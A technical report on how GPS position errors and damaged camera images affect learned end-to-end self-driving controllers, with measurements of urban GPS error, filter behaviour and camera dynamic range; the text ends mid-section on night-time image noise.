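# GPS and camera failures in self-driving cars with learned end-to-end controllers

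## What an end-to-end controller receives, and what counts as a failure

An end-to-end controller is a neural network that turns the readings of a car's sensors into steering, or into a short planned path that simpler software then steers along. Its main sensor is nearly always a camera. Many designs also take in the car's speed and some indication of the route, and the route usually depends on GPS. (GPS here means satellite positioning in general, so it includes Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou as well as the American system.)

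On ordinary roads, low sun, rain and dirt spoil camera images, and tunnels and tall buildings block or reflect satellite signals. Whether the car then leaves its lane depends on the size of the error, which inputs the network has, what it learned to use each one for, and whether other software in the car detects the fault.

ALVINN, an early end-to-end controller that Dean Pomerleau built in the late 1980s, used a small neural network to steer a car from camera and laser range finder data. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 survey of more than 270 papers by Chen, Wu and colleagues, defines an end-to-end system as one that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a plan or control commands, and in which every part can be adjusted by the same training signal. Some recent end-to-end designs keep recognisable stages for perception and planning but train them together.

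### Modular systems and the map

The older and more common approach is a modular system, built from separate stages. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual stages as perception, localization, planning and control. Localization finds where the car is, typically on a detailed map that already contains the lanes. The planner then lays a path in map coordinates, and the control stage follows it.

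In that arrangement, a position error shifts the car within its lane by roughly the same amount. If the system estimates that the car is half a metre further left than it is, it will steer until the car sits half a metre too far right, unless another module catches the mistake. GPS alone is rarely accurate enough for lane positioning, so modular systems also match laser or camera readings against the map.

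An end-to-end controller can see the lane in the image, so in principle it needs a position only to know where to turn. But nobody assigns lane keeping to the camera and navigation to the GPS. During training, the network learns to use whatever combination of inputs best reproduces the driving it learns from. In a modular system, an engineer can usually trace an error to one module, but Tampuu and colleagues point out that this is much harder in a network with few intermediate outputs.

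### DAVE-2: one image in, one steering command out

NVIDIA's DAVE-2, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), is one of the simplest working designs. A nine-layer network receives images from one camera behind the middle of the windscreen and outputs a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Zero means straight ahead, negative values mean left and positive values mean right, so the correct output for a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 m is 0.02. The system runs at 30 frames a second.

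The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so a network trained only on their driving would have no examples of how to return there, and the car would slowly drift off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore recorded with two extra cameras, on the left and right, for training only, and used their pictures to imitate a car that had strayed. They paired each altered picture with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

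DAVE-2 receives no speed, route or position, so a GPS fault cannot affect its steering. A camera fault affects its only input, and because each command comes from one image, a frozen picture produces the same steering for as long as it lasts. DAVE-2 learned only from stretches where the driver was keeping to a lane, and its developers left lane changes and turns from one road to another out of their road results.

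### Current designs: a target point in, a path out

Camera images don't tell a car which way to go at a junction to reach its destination, so current research designs add that information. A typical design takes in images from several cameras, some part of the ego state (the car's own position, heading, speed and acceleration, as its sensors estimate them) and a navigation signal. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), the navigation signal is either a command such as "turn left" or a target point, which is a point on the planned route in coordinates relative to the car.

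The network outputs a path, usually a short series of waypoints, and a separate controller turns it into steering. In Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA driving simulator, the standard controller steers towards a point about 4 m ahead on the network's path.

The target point is where GPS can enter the steering. A route planner holds the route as a line of points in map coordinates and picks one ahead of the car. If *w* is that route point, *x* the car's estimated position and *ψ* its estimated heading, the network receives

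$$p = R(-\psi)\,(w - x)$$

where *R*(−*ψ*) rotates the difference from map directions into the car's own forward and sideways directions. On a real car *x* comes from GPS, usually in combination with wheel and motion sensors. Any error in *x* passes straight into *p*: if the reported position lies 2 m to the left of the true one, the target point appears 2 m too far to the right. The camera meanwhile still shows the lane where it really is, and the network has two inputs that disagree.

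Training determines which input the controller relies on more. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues cite Bernhard Jaeger and colleagues, who showed that networks given a target point learn to follow it as a shortcut for steering. So lane keeping, which one would expect the cameras to handle, may depend partly on the position estimate. Even a correct target point is a poor guide for lane keeping. *LEAD* (2025), which presents a current design called TransFuser v6, identifies the single target point as a weakness because it doesn't fully specify the route, since many different paths run through one point.

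Target points also jump when no sensor is at fault. The distance to the point shrinks as the car approaches, then grows again when the planner moves on to the next one. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined the training data for the research controllers UniAD and VAD, and found that the point stayed about 5 m ahead and moved by more than 1.5 m in fewer than 4% of frames. In the benchmark's test runs, it was roughly ten times farther away and advanced tens of metres at a time. Anyone who adds an artificial GPS jump to such a system needs to know which pattern the network was trained on.

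A command contains no coordinates, but it still depends on the position estimate, because software uses the car's estimated position along the route to decide when to issue it. If the estimate is 20 m ahead of the car, "turn right" arrives 20 m early. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues illustrate the danger with a route-planning mismatch rather than a GPS fault. The car receives "turn right" too soon, starts to rotate, and then receives "straight" at the junction, a combination absent from its training. Routes given in words presumably carry the same risk. EMMA, a Waymo research model covered in AI Engineer's *Waymo's EMMA* (2025), takes camera video and routing text and returns future waypoints.

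### What developers document about cars on the road

The best-documented system in private cars is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma. Its network outputs a desired curvature, the same quantity as DAVE-2's 1/r. For a time, an optional feature also gave the network a picture of the map with the route drawn in, and later a row of left, straight or right entries covering the road from 500 m behind the car to 500 m ahead. In the notes to *openpilot 0.9.7*, comma said it was removing the feature "temporarily" because the network's limited ability to carry out the manoeuvres made the feature unreliable.

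The notes to *openpilot 0.10.3* list three inputs to the part of the network that decides how to drive: features from the camera images, a signal for manoeuvres such as lane changes and turns, and the side of the road on which traffic drives. The list doesn't include a route or a position. In *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, that part uses the last two seconds at five frames a second, so a bad frame is one of about ten, whereas it would be DAVE-2's entire input.

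GPS also used to affect openpilot's control indirectly. openpilot estimates the car's motion and orientation, then uses the estimate to derive quantities that directly influence control, such as the steering-angle offset. Comma removed GPS from this estimate too, because erratic readings could degrade it in rare cases. Based on this documentation, a GPS fault should no longer affect openpilot's steering.

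Tesla publishes less. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the manual chapter on Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD relies primarily on cameras and gains accuracy from up-to-date maps. If the driver sets no destination, the car chooses the most probable path or suggests a destination. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, third-party notes on slides by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, lists more inputs: seven cameras, navigation maps and the route for the next few miles, motion data at 100 readings a second, and sound. The outputs are steering and acceleration. Teslarati reported that Elluswamy has also contrasted this single network with the modular systems of most competitors.

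So the route does enter Tesla's network. The manual doesn't explain how a GPS position becomes that route input, how much the steering depends on it, or what happens when the map and images disagree. Tesla does warn in *Limitations and Warnings* that GPS limitations can make the car slow down, especially near exits, but this warning appears under cruise control rather than FSD.

### Forms of fault

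Faults differ in form as well as in size. The numbers in the table are illustrations.

| Form | In the reported position | In the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings scatter by 2 m around the true position | Random speckle in a dark scene |
| Constant bias | Every reading lies 2 m to the left | A bent mount points the camera 1° to one side |
| Jump | The position moves 20 m between two readings and the car does not | The mount slips and the whole view shifts at once |
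| Slow drift | The error grows by 10 cm a second, to 6 m after a minute | The lens gradually fogs |
| Frozen data | The last position repeats; after 2 s at 15 m/s it lies 30 m behind the car | The same frame repeats |
| Outage | No position arrives | No image arrives |
| Partial obstruction | Buildings hide part of the sky and the receiver works with fewer satellites | Mud covers a corner of the view |

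One cause can produce several of these failures in a row. In a tunnel, the receiver may lose its signal, the software may keep repeating the last position, and the reported position may jump when the car comes out.

These forms of failure also differ in how easily software can detect them. An outage is obvious because the data stop. A constant bias is harder to detect because each reading still arrives on time and is consistent with the previous one. Slow drift is also harder to detect because each change is small enough to look like ordinary movement. Averaging several readings reduces noise but not bias. An experiment that only switches a sensor off therefore shows little about how a controller handles incorrect readings.

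### Measures of failure

A sensor fault becomes a driving failure only when it makes the car do something wrong. Researchers look for these failures in two kinds of test.

In an open-loop test, the controller receives recorded data and its output does not control a car. Suppose the recording shows a right-hand bend with a radius of 100 m, where the human driver held a curvature of 0.010 per metre, and the controller outputs 0.012. The error is 0.002 per metre, but the next frame still comes from the human's drive.

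In a closed-loop test the controller drives, in simulation or on a road, and its errors change what it receives next. If the same curvature error of 0.002 persists, the car drifts about 0.4 m towards the inside of the bend after 20 m of travel and about 1.6 m after 40 m (half the error times the distance squared). A good network detects the offset in the image and steers back. A network that was not trained on images from that position may not, a problem Tampuu and colleagues discuss as distribution shift. Closed-loop tests are therefore the more faithful of the two, although Chen and colleagues caution that simulator results do not necessarily carry over to real roads.

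Cross-track error is the sideways distance between the path driven and a reference path, often the centre of the lane. In the example, it is 0.4 m after 20 m.

A lane departure happens when any part of the car unintentionally crosses the boundary of its lane, or the edge of the drivable road where no lanes are marked. Whether a given cross-track error causes a departure therefore depends on the widths of the car and the lane. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so the car in the example departs after about 28 m. In a 2.8 m lane it would have had only 0.45 m on each side.

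Bojarski and colleagues tested their network in a simulator that shifted each frame of recorded video to match where the network would have taken the car. The simulator counted a virtual intervention whenever the car strayed more than 1 m from the lane centre. In the 3.5 m lane above, the car would already be over the line. They counted each intervention as six seconds and reported the remaining share of the time as "autonomy", so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. On a typical road drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. If each takeover lasted six seconds, that is about one takeover every five minutes with a working camera. Tests of damaged cameras need a baseline like this to separate errors caused by the damage from errors the controller makes anyway.

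Driving score, the usual measure in CARLA, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that completes 90% of its route and has one collision, with a penalty factor of 0.6, scores 54 out of 100. Another car could also score 54 by completing 54% of its route without an infraction, so the score alone does not show whether a car left its lane. *LEAD* reports a score of 95 for TransFuser v6 on Bench2Drive.

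A network can also score well because of steering it did not do. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the network's steering and aims at the route's target point instead, in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. When they switched this off, UniAD fell from 53.42 to 19.76 on a ten-route subset, while VAD barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A dummy driver that ignored every sensor, held a constant speed and steered at the target point scored 48.57. With only ten routes, a single route can shift the average by up to ten points, but UniAD's drop is too large for one route to explain. Under the default controller, a network with ruined camera images could therefore keep much of its score because the controller was steering in its place.

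## Measurements of GPS error and signal loss on real roads

Controllers that use a target point are exposed to GPS errors and signal loss on the road. On open highways, an ordinary car receiver is usually accurate to within a few metres. Among tall buildings, errors of tens of metres are common, and errors can briefly reach hundreds of metres. In tunnels, there is no GPS position.

### How a receiver finds its position

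Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time at which the signal left. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap, however, and a clock error of one microsecond adds 300 m to every distance, so engineers call the raw measurement a pseudorange. Cioacă, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time loosely coupled GNSS and IMU integration via Factor Graph Optimization*, write it as

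$$\rho = \lVert p - s \rVert + c\,(\delta_r - \delta_s) + T + I + \varepsilon$$

where *p* is the receiver's position, *s* the satellite's, *c* the speed of light, and *δ<sub>r</sub>* and *δ<sub>s</sub>* the clock errors of receiver and satellite. *T* and *I* are delays in the lower atmosphere and the ionosphere, and *ε* is everything left over, reflections included. Broadcast data and standard models supply *s*, *δ<sub>s</sub>*, *T* and *I* well enough. That leaves four unknowns, the three coordinates and the receiver's clock error, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A second satellite system runs on its own time and adds a fifth unknown.

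The receiver solves these equations by improving a guess. It starts from a rough position, works out the pseudoranges it should have measured there, and subtracts them from the ones it did measure. Lee and Leib (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Weighted Least Squares GNSS Positioning*, give the correction to the guess as

$$\Delta x = (H^{T} W H)^{-1} H^{T} W\, \Delta\rho$$

Here Δ*ρ* is the list of differences, *H* holds the directions to the satellites, and *W* holds a weight for each satellite based on its estimated reliability. The receiver repeats the step until the correction is negligible. When there are more satellites than unknowns, no position fits all the distances exactly, so the formula gives the position that minimizes the weighted sum of the squared remaining differences.

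An error in one satellite's measured distance therefore shifts the car's calculated position. Suppose that, with a given satellite geometry and set of weights, each metre of error in that distance moves the position 0.3 m sideways. If the distance is 37 m too long and the others are right, the car appears about 11 m to one side of its true position. If a building then hides the satellite, the receiver leaves it out, and the reported position jumps back 11 m at the next reading.

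### Blocked and reflected signals

Tall buildings hide satellites, and those still visible from a narrow street tend to lie overhead or along the street. Distances to these satellites fix the car's position less accurately across the street, the direction that matters for lane keeping, than along it.

Buildings also reflect signals. In multipath, the reflected copies overlap with the direct signal and distort its timing. Where a building blocks the direct signal, the receiver may still pick up a reflection from the opposite facade and measure the length of that longer path. According to Lee and Leib, the resulting distance errors can exceed a kilometre in extreme cases.

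*3D LiDAR Aided GNSS NLOS Mitigation in Urban Canyons* (2021) lists more ordinary errors, for six satellites at one moment in a built-up street. One satellite, received only by reflection, had an error of about 37 m. Another had 35 m of multipath error, and the other four had errors of 5 to 8 m. The two worst satellites were about 50 degrees above the horizon, so the common practice of ignoring low satellites would not have removed them (Lee and Leib drop everything below 15 degrees). Filtering by signal strength would not have been reliable either, because a second reflected signal was weaker than the first but had an error of only 6 m.

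Lee and Leib show how much a GPS position can depend on which satellites are used. At one moment in Shinjuku, Tokyo, a u-blox ZED-F9P, a mass-market receiver, had signals from 13 satellites. Using all 13 gave a position 73.7 m from the true one, while using only the best five gave a position 4.7 m away, so the two positions were at least 69 m apart. If buildings had blocked the other eight satellites a second later, the reported position could have jumped by about that distance.

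A car could not have picked those five signals, because Lee and Leib found them by checking combinations against the true position. Their machine-learning method assessed the signals without using that position, and at that moment its error was nearly 139 m, larger than the error from using all the signals.

### Errors on highways

*Standalone and RTK GNSS on 30,000 km of North American Highways* (Reid, Pervez and colleagues, 2019) describes Ford's road campaign, the largest in this report, which covered 27,500 km in the United States and Canada over 355 hours in 2018. Each car carried a single-frequency production automotive receiver and a reference unit that combined two survey-grade receivers with inertial sensors. The reference unit also used real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), which measures the phase of the radio wave and applies corrections from ground stations to reach centimetre-level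 accuracy.

The automotive receiver's sideways error was below 1.92 m for 68% of readings, 3.88 m for 95% and 5.74 m for 99%. It was within 0.5 m only 21% of the time. A car has only about 0.8 m to spare on each side in a 3.5 m lane, so this receiver could identify which road the car was on but seldom its position in the lane. The survey-grade unit estimated its own sideways position to within 0.5 m 91% of the time.

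If anything, the comparison understates the cheap receiver's error. Reid and colleagues measured that error only where the reference position's estimated uncertainty was within 10 cm, which was about 55% of positions and probably the stretches with the clearest sky. They also removed constant offsets before measuring, assuming a carmaker could calibrate them out. The survey-grade figures cover the whole route, including the bad stretches, but they rely on the unit's own estimate of its uncertainty, not an independent check.

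Correction services have since narrowed the gap between the two classes. According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), Trimble's service kept horizontal error below 0.5 m 95% of the time with consumer-grade receivers and antennas, and a rival service reached similar accuracy on a drive across the United States.

### Errors in cities

City results are much worse and less consistent. *GICI-LIB* (2023) covers roads from open sky to dense city, and three drives from UrbanNav, a public set of sensor recordings from Hong Kong. The figures are for standard positioning, without centimetre-level methods.

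| Route | Satellites, average | Time with a position | RMS error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sky | 36 | 100% | 1.57 m | 5.75 m |
| Tree-lined | 32 | 100% | 4.04 m | 18.1 m |
| Typical urban | 22 | 100% | 8.12 m | 205.4 m |
| Dense urban | 21 | 99% | 18.2 m | 746.2 m |
| UrbanNav, medium | 13 | 100% | 30.2 m | 209.0 m |
| UrbanNav, deep | 12 | 93% | 20.7 m | 442.8 m |
| UrbanNav, harsh | 13 | 99% | 39.3 m | 472.1 m |

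A few large errors can dominate the RMS error, which is the square root of the mean squared error. One reading that is off by 746 m among 2,000 perfect ones gives an RMS error of about 17 m, while the median error is zero. A car on the dense urban route may therefore have had a usable position for much of the drive and a useless one for short stretches.

Signal processing affects measured GPS error about as much as the street does. On UrbanNav's medium route, *GICI-LIB* reports a position all of the time, with an RMS error of 30.2 m. Cioacă and colleagues processed the same drive with different software and got positions only about 40% of the time, with RMS errors of 29.2 m on the first lap and 13.2 m on the second. Lee and Leib used only GPS satellites, received with a low-cost u-blox M8T, weighted them all equally, and got about 192 m. Part of the difference probably comes from how readily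 each program outputs a doubtful position. A figure for GPS error in Hong Kong is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which receiver, satellites and software were used.

A receiver's built-in software can be fairly accurate. *Time-correlated Window Carrier-phase Aided GNSS Positioning Using Factor Graph Optimization* (2021) reports a mean horizontal error of 6.23 m and a maximum of 38.53 m for the output of a u-blox receiver in one urban canyon. But in the six-satellite street described above, the mean error for a u-blox was 30.68 m.

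A car's GPS position can also wander while the car is stationary. *Improved GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments Using a Logistic Error Model* (2026) reports that ordinary least squares produced frequent error spikes above 200 m, with a peak near 280 m, at a fixed spot beside a high-rise.

RTK can reach lane-level accuracy even downtown. *Deep urban unaided precise Global Navigation Satellite System vehicle positioning* (2019) reports that in central Austin, the software settled on a precise solution 87% of the time, and 95% of the horizontal errors in those solutions were under 14 cm. For 2.4% of the time, it settled on a wrong solution, more than 30 cm from the true position. This is a problem because the software labels these positions as its most precise.

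### Outages, tunnels and interference

Most outages on ordinary roads are short. Reid and colleagues' survey-grade unit had no satellite position 2.7% of the time, and 95% of the gaps in standard positioning lasted less than 7 seconds. RTK was less reliable, with a median gap of 11 seconds in its most precise mode and some gaps of more than a minute. The chance of losing even standard positioning at some point within 4 seconds, about the length of a lane change, was 4.5%. The unit used only the American and Russian satellites. A current receiver that uses all four systems should do better, except under overpasses, which block the signals from all of them.

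Small obstructions on city streets also interrupt GPS. *GVINS* (2021) reports constant outages under road signs and bridges during a drive through a crowded part of Hong Kong. In a separate indoor-outdoor test from the same paper, RTK still produced positions during an outage, with errors of up to 80 m. Teheran-ro in Seoul is an extreme case. *Seamless Accurate Positioning in Deep Urban Area based on Mode Switching* (2022) reports that only four satellites are visible there, even with every satellite system in use, and that no position is available for about 10% of the day.

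Software cannot always detect an outage from the satellite count. Reid and colleagues' reference unit dropped to zero satellites under overpasses, but the automotive receiver beside it did not show those drops and seemed to report something like the average number of satellites above the horizon.

Tunnels cause the longest predictable outages. *An Experimental Validation of Accurate and Precise GNSS Time Synchronization* (2020) gives the length of Australia's longest tunnel as 5.25 km, which a car travelling at 60 km/h would take a little over five minutes to cross. Other sensors do not easily make up for the lost signal. *Hong Kong UrbanNav* (2023) still calls tunnels a major challenge after tests that included cameras and laser scanners.

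Radio interference, including jamming, can also drown out the signal, and Cioacă and colleagues list it among the causes of poor positioning in cities. Reid and colleagues' 355 hours of driving data do not show how often this happens to cars, because they attribute their dropouts to overpasses, buildings, terrain and gaps in cellular coverage and do not count interference separately.

### Driving through an outage on motion sensors

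When GPS stops, the car can estimate where it is by tracking its movement from its last known position. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turning, and wheel sensors measure distance traveled. Each estimate starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate.

An accelerometer with a constant bias *b* gives a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, because the software integrates the acceleration twice. A bias of 0.001 g, or 0.0098 m/s², causes an error of about 18 m after a minute. An error of just 0.06 degrees in the sensor's estimated tilt produces a bias of about this size, because the software counts part of gravity as acceleration.

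Measuring wheel speed removes most of this error along the road, because the software no longer has to derive speed from acceleration. A 1% error in the assumed tyre circumference still adds 10 m of error per kilometre, and a heading error of 0.5 degrees puts the estimate 8.7 m to the side after 1 km. The table gives both errors at 60 km/h.

| Time without GPS | Distance driven | Error from 0.001 g of bias, no wheel speed | Sideways error from 0.5° of heading |
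|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 67 m | 0.08 m | 0.6 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 60 s | 1 km | 18 m | 8.7 m |
| 315 s (the Australian tunnel) | 5.25 km | 490 m | 46 m |

The gyroscope in Reid and colleagues' reference unit is better, with a rated stability of 2 degrees an hour. If it drifted steadily at that rate with no correction, the sideways error at the end of the tunnel would be about 8 m instead of 46 m, which is still more than the width of two lanes.

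Because of this drift, Cioacă and colleagues let their software run on inertial sensors alone for at most 4 seconds at a time. At startup, the software also needed typically three to five GPS positions in a row before it produced a proper result, because inertial sensors cannot supply the initial heading.

### Rejecting a jump, and missing a drift

A common way to combine GPS with motion sensors is a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the position together with a figure for how uncertain that estimate is. Between GPS readings the filter predicts the next position from the motion sensors. When a reading arrives, the filter can compare the surprise with the uncertainty it expected:

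$$d^2 = \frac{(z - \hat{x})^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

where *z* is the GPS reading, *x̂* the prediction, and *σ<sub>p</sub>* and *σ<sub>g</sub>* their standard deviations. Take a prediction good to 0.5 m and GPS good to 1 m. The denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so a jump of 8 m gives 64/1.25, or about 51. If the errors follow a bell curve, 99% of honest readings stay below 6.6 in one dimension, and the filter throws this one out. Anything within about 2.9 m of the prediction passes.

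The filter moves its estimate by only a fraction of the difference between the GPS reading and its prediction, here 0.25/1.25, or one fifth. Without the test, the 8 m jump would still have shifted the estimate by 1.6 m, twice the car's spare room in a 3.5 m lane.

Real GPS errors don't follow a bell curve very well. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) examines an hour of urban distance measurements from a u-blox ZED-F9P, corrected using a reference station. A bell curve matched to the middle 95% of the errors fit the data up to about 2 m, but larger errors were more common than the curve predicts. An engineer who relies on the 99% limit should expect it to reject more than one reading in a hundred.

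The test also depends on the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty. After a minute in a tunnel, a well-tuned filter may put that uncertainty at 18 m. The same 8 m jump then gives 64/325, about 0.2, and passes easily. So the filter is least able to reject a false position just after the exit, when it most needs an accurate one. Conversely, if an overconfident filter has drifted 18 m but puts its uncertainty at 0.5 m, it rejects the correct GPS reading, and the car keeps using the wrong position.

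A slow drift can pass the test even when the filter is tuned correctly. Suppose reflections push the GPS position sideways by 10 cm a second, with one reading a second and the same standard deviations of 0.5 m and 1 m. The filter corrects by a fifth of the surprise each time, so it falls behind until the surprise reaches 0.5 m, and then moves 10 cm with each reading. Leaving random noise aside, the test value is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, well below the threshold of 6.6. After a minute, GPS is 6 m off and the filter's estimate is about 5.6 m off, but the test has rejected no readings. On the same assumptions, a steady drift of nearly 0.6 m a second would also pass.

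Software can check whether GPS readings keep differing from the predicted position in the same direction. In this example, however, the average difference over 20 readings would still be only about two standard deviations from zero, and by then the position estimate would be off by more than a metre.

Cioacă and colleagues saw a similar effect in real data, using software that can use later GPS readings to refine an earlier position before finalizing it. On one stretch of the Hong Kong drive with poor reception, each added reading made the estimate fit the measurements better but increased the position error. The readings were roughly consistent with one another but wrong.

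### Error patterns for experiments

Injecting GPS faults into a test requires choosing how the error changes over time. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns. In the ramp, the position drifts away steadily for 4 to 10 seconds and then jumps back, as it might when the signal returns after a bridge. Gaussian noise scatters each reading around the true position, like unfiltered GPS. Perlin noise moves the position smoothly from side to side, like the output of a badly tuned filter with a poor signal.

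In one experiment, researchers added Gaussian or Perlin noise to the positions in the training data of a network that draws maps from camera images. With offsets of up to 2 m, the network's accuracy score fell from 45.8 to 42.1 under Gaussian noise and to 27.0 under Perlin noise. Some of the difference between the two results may be due to the size of the typical error, since the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of only 0.5 m.

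Blumberg and colleagues chose their settings by drawing the distorted paths over aerial photographs and keeping the ones that matched their experience. The shapes are plausible, but the durations and sizes were not measured, and a 2 m limit is small compared with the city errors above. The straight ramp is also a simplification, because the position error from an uncorrected accelerometer bias grows with the square of time.

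The road campaigns compared recorded positions with a reference, but no end-to-end controller was using those positions to steer. The position logs therefore can't show how an error would affect driving. The same 2 m error might take a car out of its lane with one controller and barely change its path with another.

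## Measurements of how light, dirt and hardware faults damage camera images

No single number describes the damage to a camera image the way a distance in metres describes a GPS error. The whole image may be washed out, or it may be clear except for a patch of mud over the lane line. Researchers therefore measure each cause separately, then test how much a network can still recognise in the images.

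### The limits of a sensor

Each pixel of a camera sensor collects light for a set exposure time and turns it into electric charge, which the camera converts into a number. A pixel that has collected all the charge it can hold is saturated, and any brighter light gives the same maximum value. In very dim light, the signal is too weak to distinguish from noise. The darkest usable level is usually defined as the brightness at which signal and noise are equal (Artmann, 2018).

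Dynamic range expresses the ratio between these two limits in decibels:

$$DR = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{L_{max}}{L_{min}}$$

*Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, by Onzon, Mannan and Heide, gives the dynamic range of a conventional sensor as about 60 to 70 dB in one exposure. Every factor of ten adds 20 dB, so the ratio of brightest to darkest light is between 1,000 and 3,200 to one. *TGTM* (2024) gives a range of 70 to 140 dB for typical automotive cameras.

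Many sensors achieve a higher dynamic range by combining a long exposure with a short one, but moving objects appear in a slightly different place in each. Very short exposures can also miss the light from LED lamps, many of which pulse too fast for the eye to notice. If the exposure falls between two pulses, a red traffic light looks switched off.

*Automotive CMOS Image Sensor Family with 2.1µm LFM Pixel*, by Innocent, Velichko and colleagues, describes a sensor from the chipmaker onsemi that avoids much of this. It covers a dynamic range of 110 dB in a single exposure of about 10 ms, which is long enough to catch at least one LED pulse. A second exposure, 100 times shorter, extends the range to 150 dB. These are onsemi's own figures, and the top end is partly extrapolated because the test lamp was not bright enough.

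Artmann points out that image quality drops at the brightness where one exposure takes over from the other. The total dynamic range doesn't reflect this drop. In the onsemi sensor, making the second exposure 100 times shorter than the first, instead of 44 times, raises the total from 143 to 150 dB, but the signal at that brightness falls from about 40 times the noise to about 20 times.

### Low sun at a tunnel mouth

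For seven weeks in autumn 2015, a calibrated camera faced the north entrance of the Gnistäng tunnel in Sweden. SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden's *Traffic-compensated luminance measurement* (2016) reports the results in candela per square metre (cd/m²), the unit for how bright a surface looks. The camera saturated at 225,000 cd/m², far below the 100 million to 1 billion cd/m² that the institute estimated for the sun's disc.

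The report has no figure for the darkest part of the view, so the table assumes 10 cd/m² for the road deeper inside the tunnel. The table also includes a night scene from HiDyn's *Good practice guide demonstrating the inter-comparability of HDR luminance measurements* (2026), in which a European measurement project set up light sources of 0.1 to 100,000 cd/m² beside a test road in Berlin.

| Sensor or scene | Brightest to darkest | Dynamic range |
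|---|---|---|
| Conventional sensor, one exposure | 1,000–3,200 : 1 | 60–70 dB |
| onsemi sensor, one exposure | 320,000 : 1 | 110 dB |
| onsemi sensor, two exposures | 32 million : 1 | 150 dB |
| Berlin night scene | 1 million : 1 | 120 dB |
| Tunnel mouth, up to the camera's limit | 22,500 : 1 | 87 dB |
| Tunnel mouth, including the sun's disc | 10–100 million : 1 | 140–160 dB |

On these figures, a conventional sensor cannot record the tunnel mouth in one exposure, even without the sun in the frame. The 110 dB sensor can record the scene with the sun in it if the sun's disc is allowed to saturate. Little would be lost, since the disc is only about half a degree wide and a car doesn't need to see detail on it.

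Sunlight also reaches pixels outside the sun's disc, because dust, scratches and the edges of the lens opening scatter it and the glass surfaces reflect it back and forth. Koren (2018) distinguishes a general fog over the image, ghost images of small bright sources, and stray light that fades with distance from the source. If the fog adds 1% of the brightness of the surrounding white areas to a black patch, the contrast between the two can't exceed 100 to one, or 40 dB, even if the sensor is rated for much more.

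The Berlin tests show the same limit in practice. HiDyn's partners photographed the scene with scientific, industrial and ordinary cameras, and merged several exposures from each to get around the sensors' limits. Their readings of the bright targets agreed to within 10%, but stray light in the lenses made readings of the darkest source and the light traps (boxes built to be almost perfectly black) vary widely. A car's camera is also behind a windscreen, and there is no time to take a long series of exposures.

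At the Swedish tunnel, the institute divided the estimated stray light in a driver's eye by the brightness of the road about ten metres inside. On 5 and 6 October this ratio peaked at 17:29 and at 07:59, so these were worse times than midday, when the total glare was greatest. The open lattice roof over this entrance lets midday light onto the road, which may explain part of the pattern.

### Tunnel exits and automatic exposure

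Automatic exposure sets the exposure of the next frame from the brightness of previous ones. When the light changes suddenly, the setting is wrong until the software adjusts. Most makers keep their methods secret, but Onzon and colleagues published the details of a neural network they trained for this job. The network's output is limited to a tenfold change in exposure per frame. To keep the picture steady, the camera applies a tenth of the change the network outputs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

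Suppose the road outside a tunnel is 100 times as bright as the road inside, and the network outputs the right correction for every frame, up to its limit. The exposure falls by a factor of ten over the first ten frames and comes within a factor of two of the correct value after another 12. At 30 frames a second, those 22 frames take about 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 15 m. Much of the image may be plain white during the first part of that stretch.

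An experiment in *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026) compared how exposure methods performed at the entrance and exit of an underpass with about 21 m of tunnel. The vehicle drove at 4.3 m/s and took four frames a second, so it travelled as far between frames as a car at 32 m/s with a camera taking 30 frames a second. The methods consistently had trouble at the exit, but all of them handled the entrance because the light faded gradually there. The low frame rate reproduces the distance between frames but not the time between them, so the results are little help in estimating how many seconds a fast car would drive with a poor image.

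Recordings are of limited use for testing exposure control, because a different exposure setting would have produced different pictures. For that reason, *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021) used only data collected on the road, including 18 passes through tunnels in Toronto and London, Ontario. Open-loop tests of steering networks leave out exposure control, because the camera's exposure errors can't be changed after recording.

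Better exposure control helps perception. Onzon and colleagues mounted cameras side by side on a test vehicle, and their method scored 6.6 points higher than conventional automatic exposure in average precision, a standard measure of object detection. Sensors with a wide dynamic range may avoid the delay in adjusting exposure after a change of light. Innocent and colleagues argue that with a range of 150 dB, the exposure can stay fixed in most situations.

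### Noise and blur in the dark

At night, the shortage of light adds noise to camera images. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, calculate that over large parts of a night road scene, a typical small pixel collects a few dozen photons in a 16 ms exposure. Photons arrive at random, and the standard deviation of their count is the square root of the average. A pixel that receives 36 photons on average will often count 30 or 42, an error of 17%, even in a perfect sensor. With 3,600 photons, the error would be under 2%. At 36 photons per pixel, a worn lane line that is only 10% brighter than the asphalt is lost in the noise unless the software averages over many pixels.

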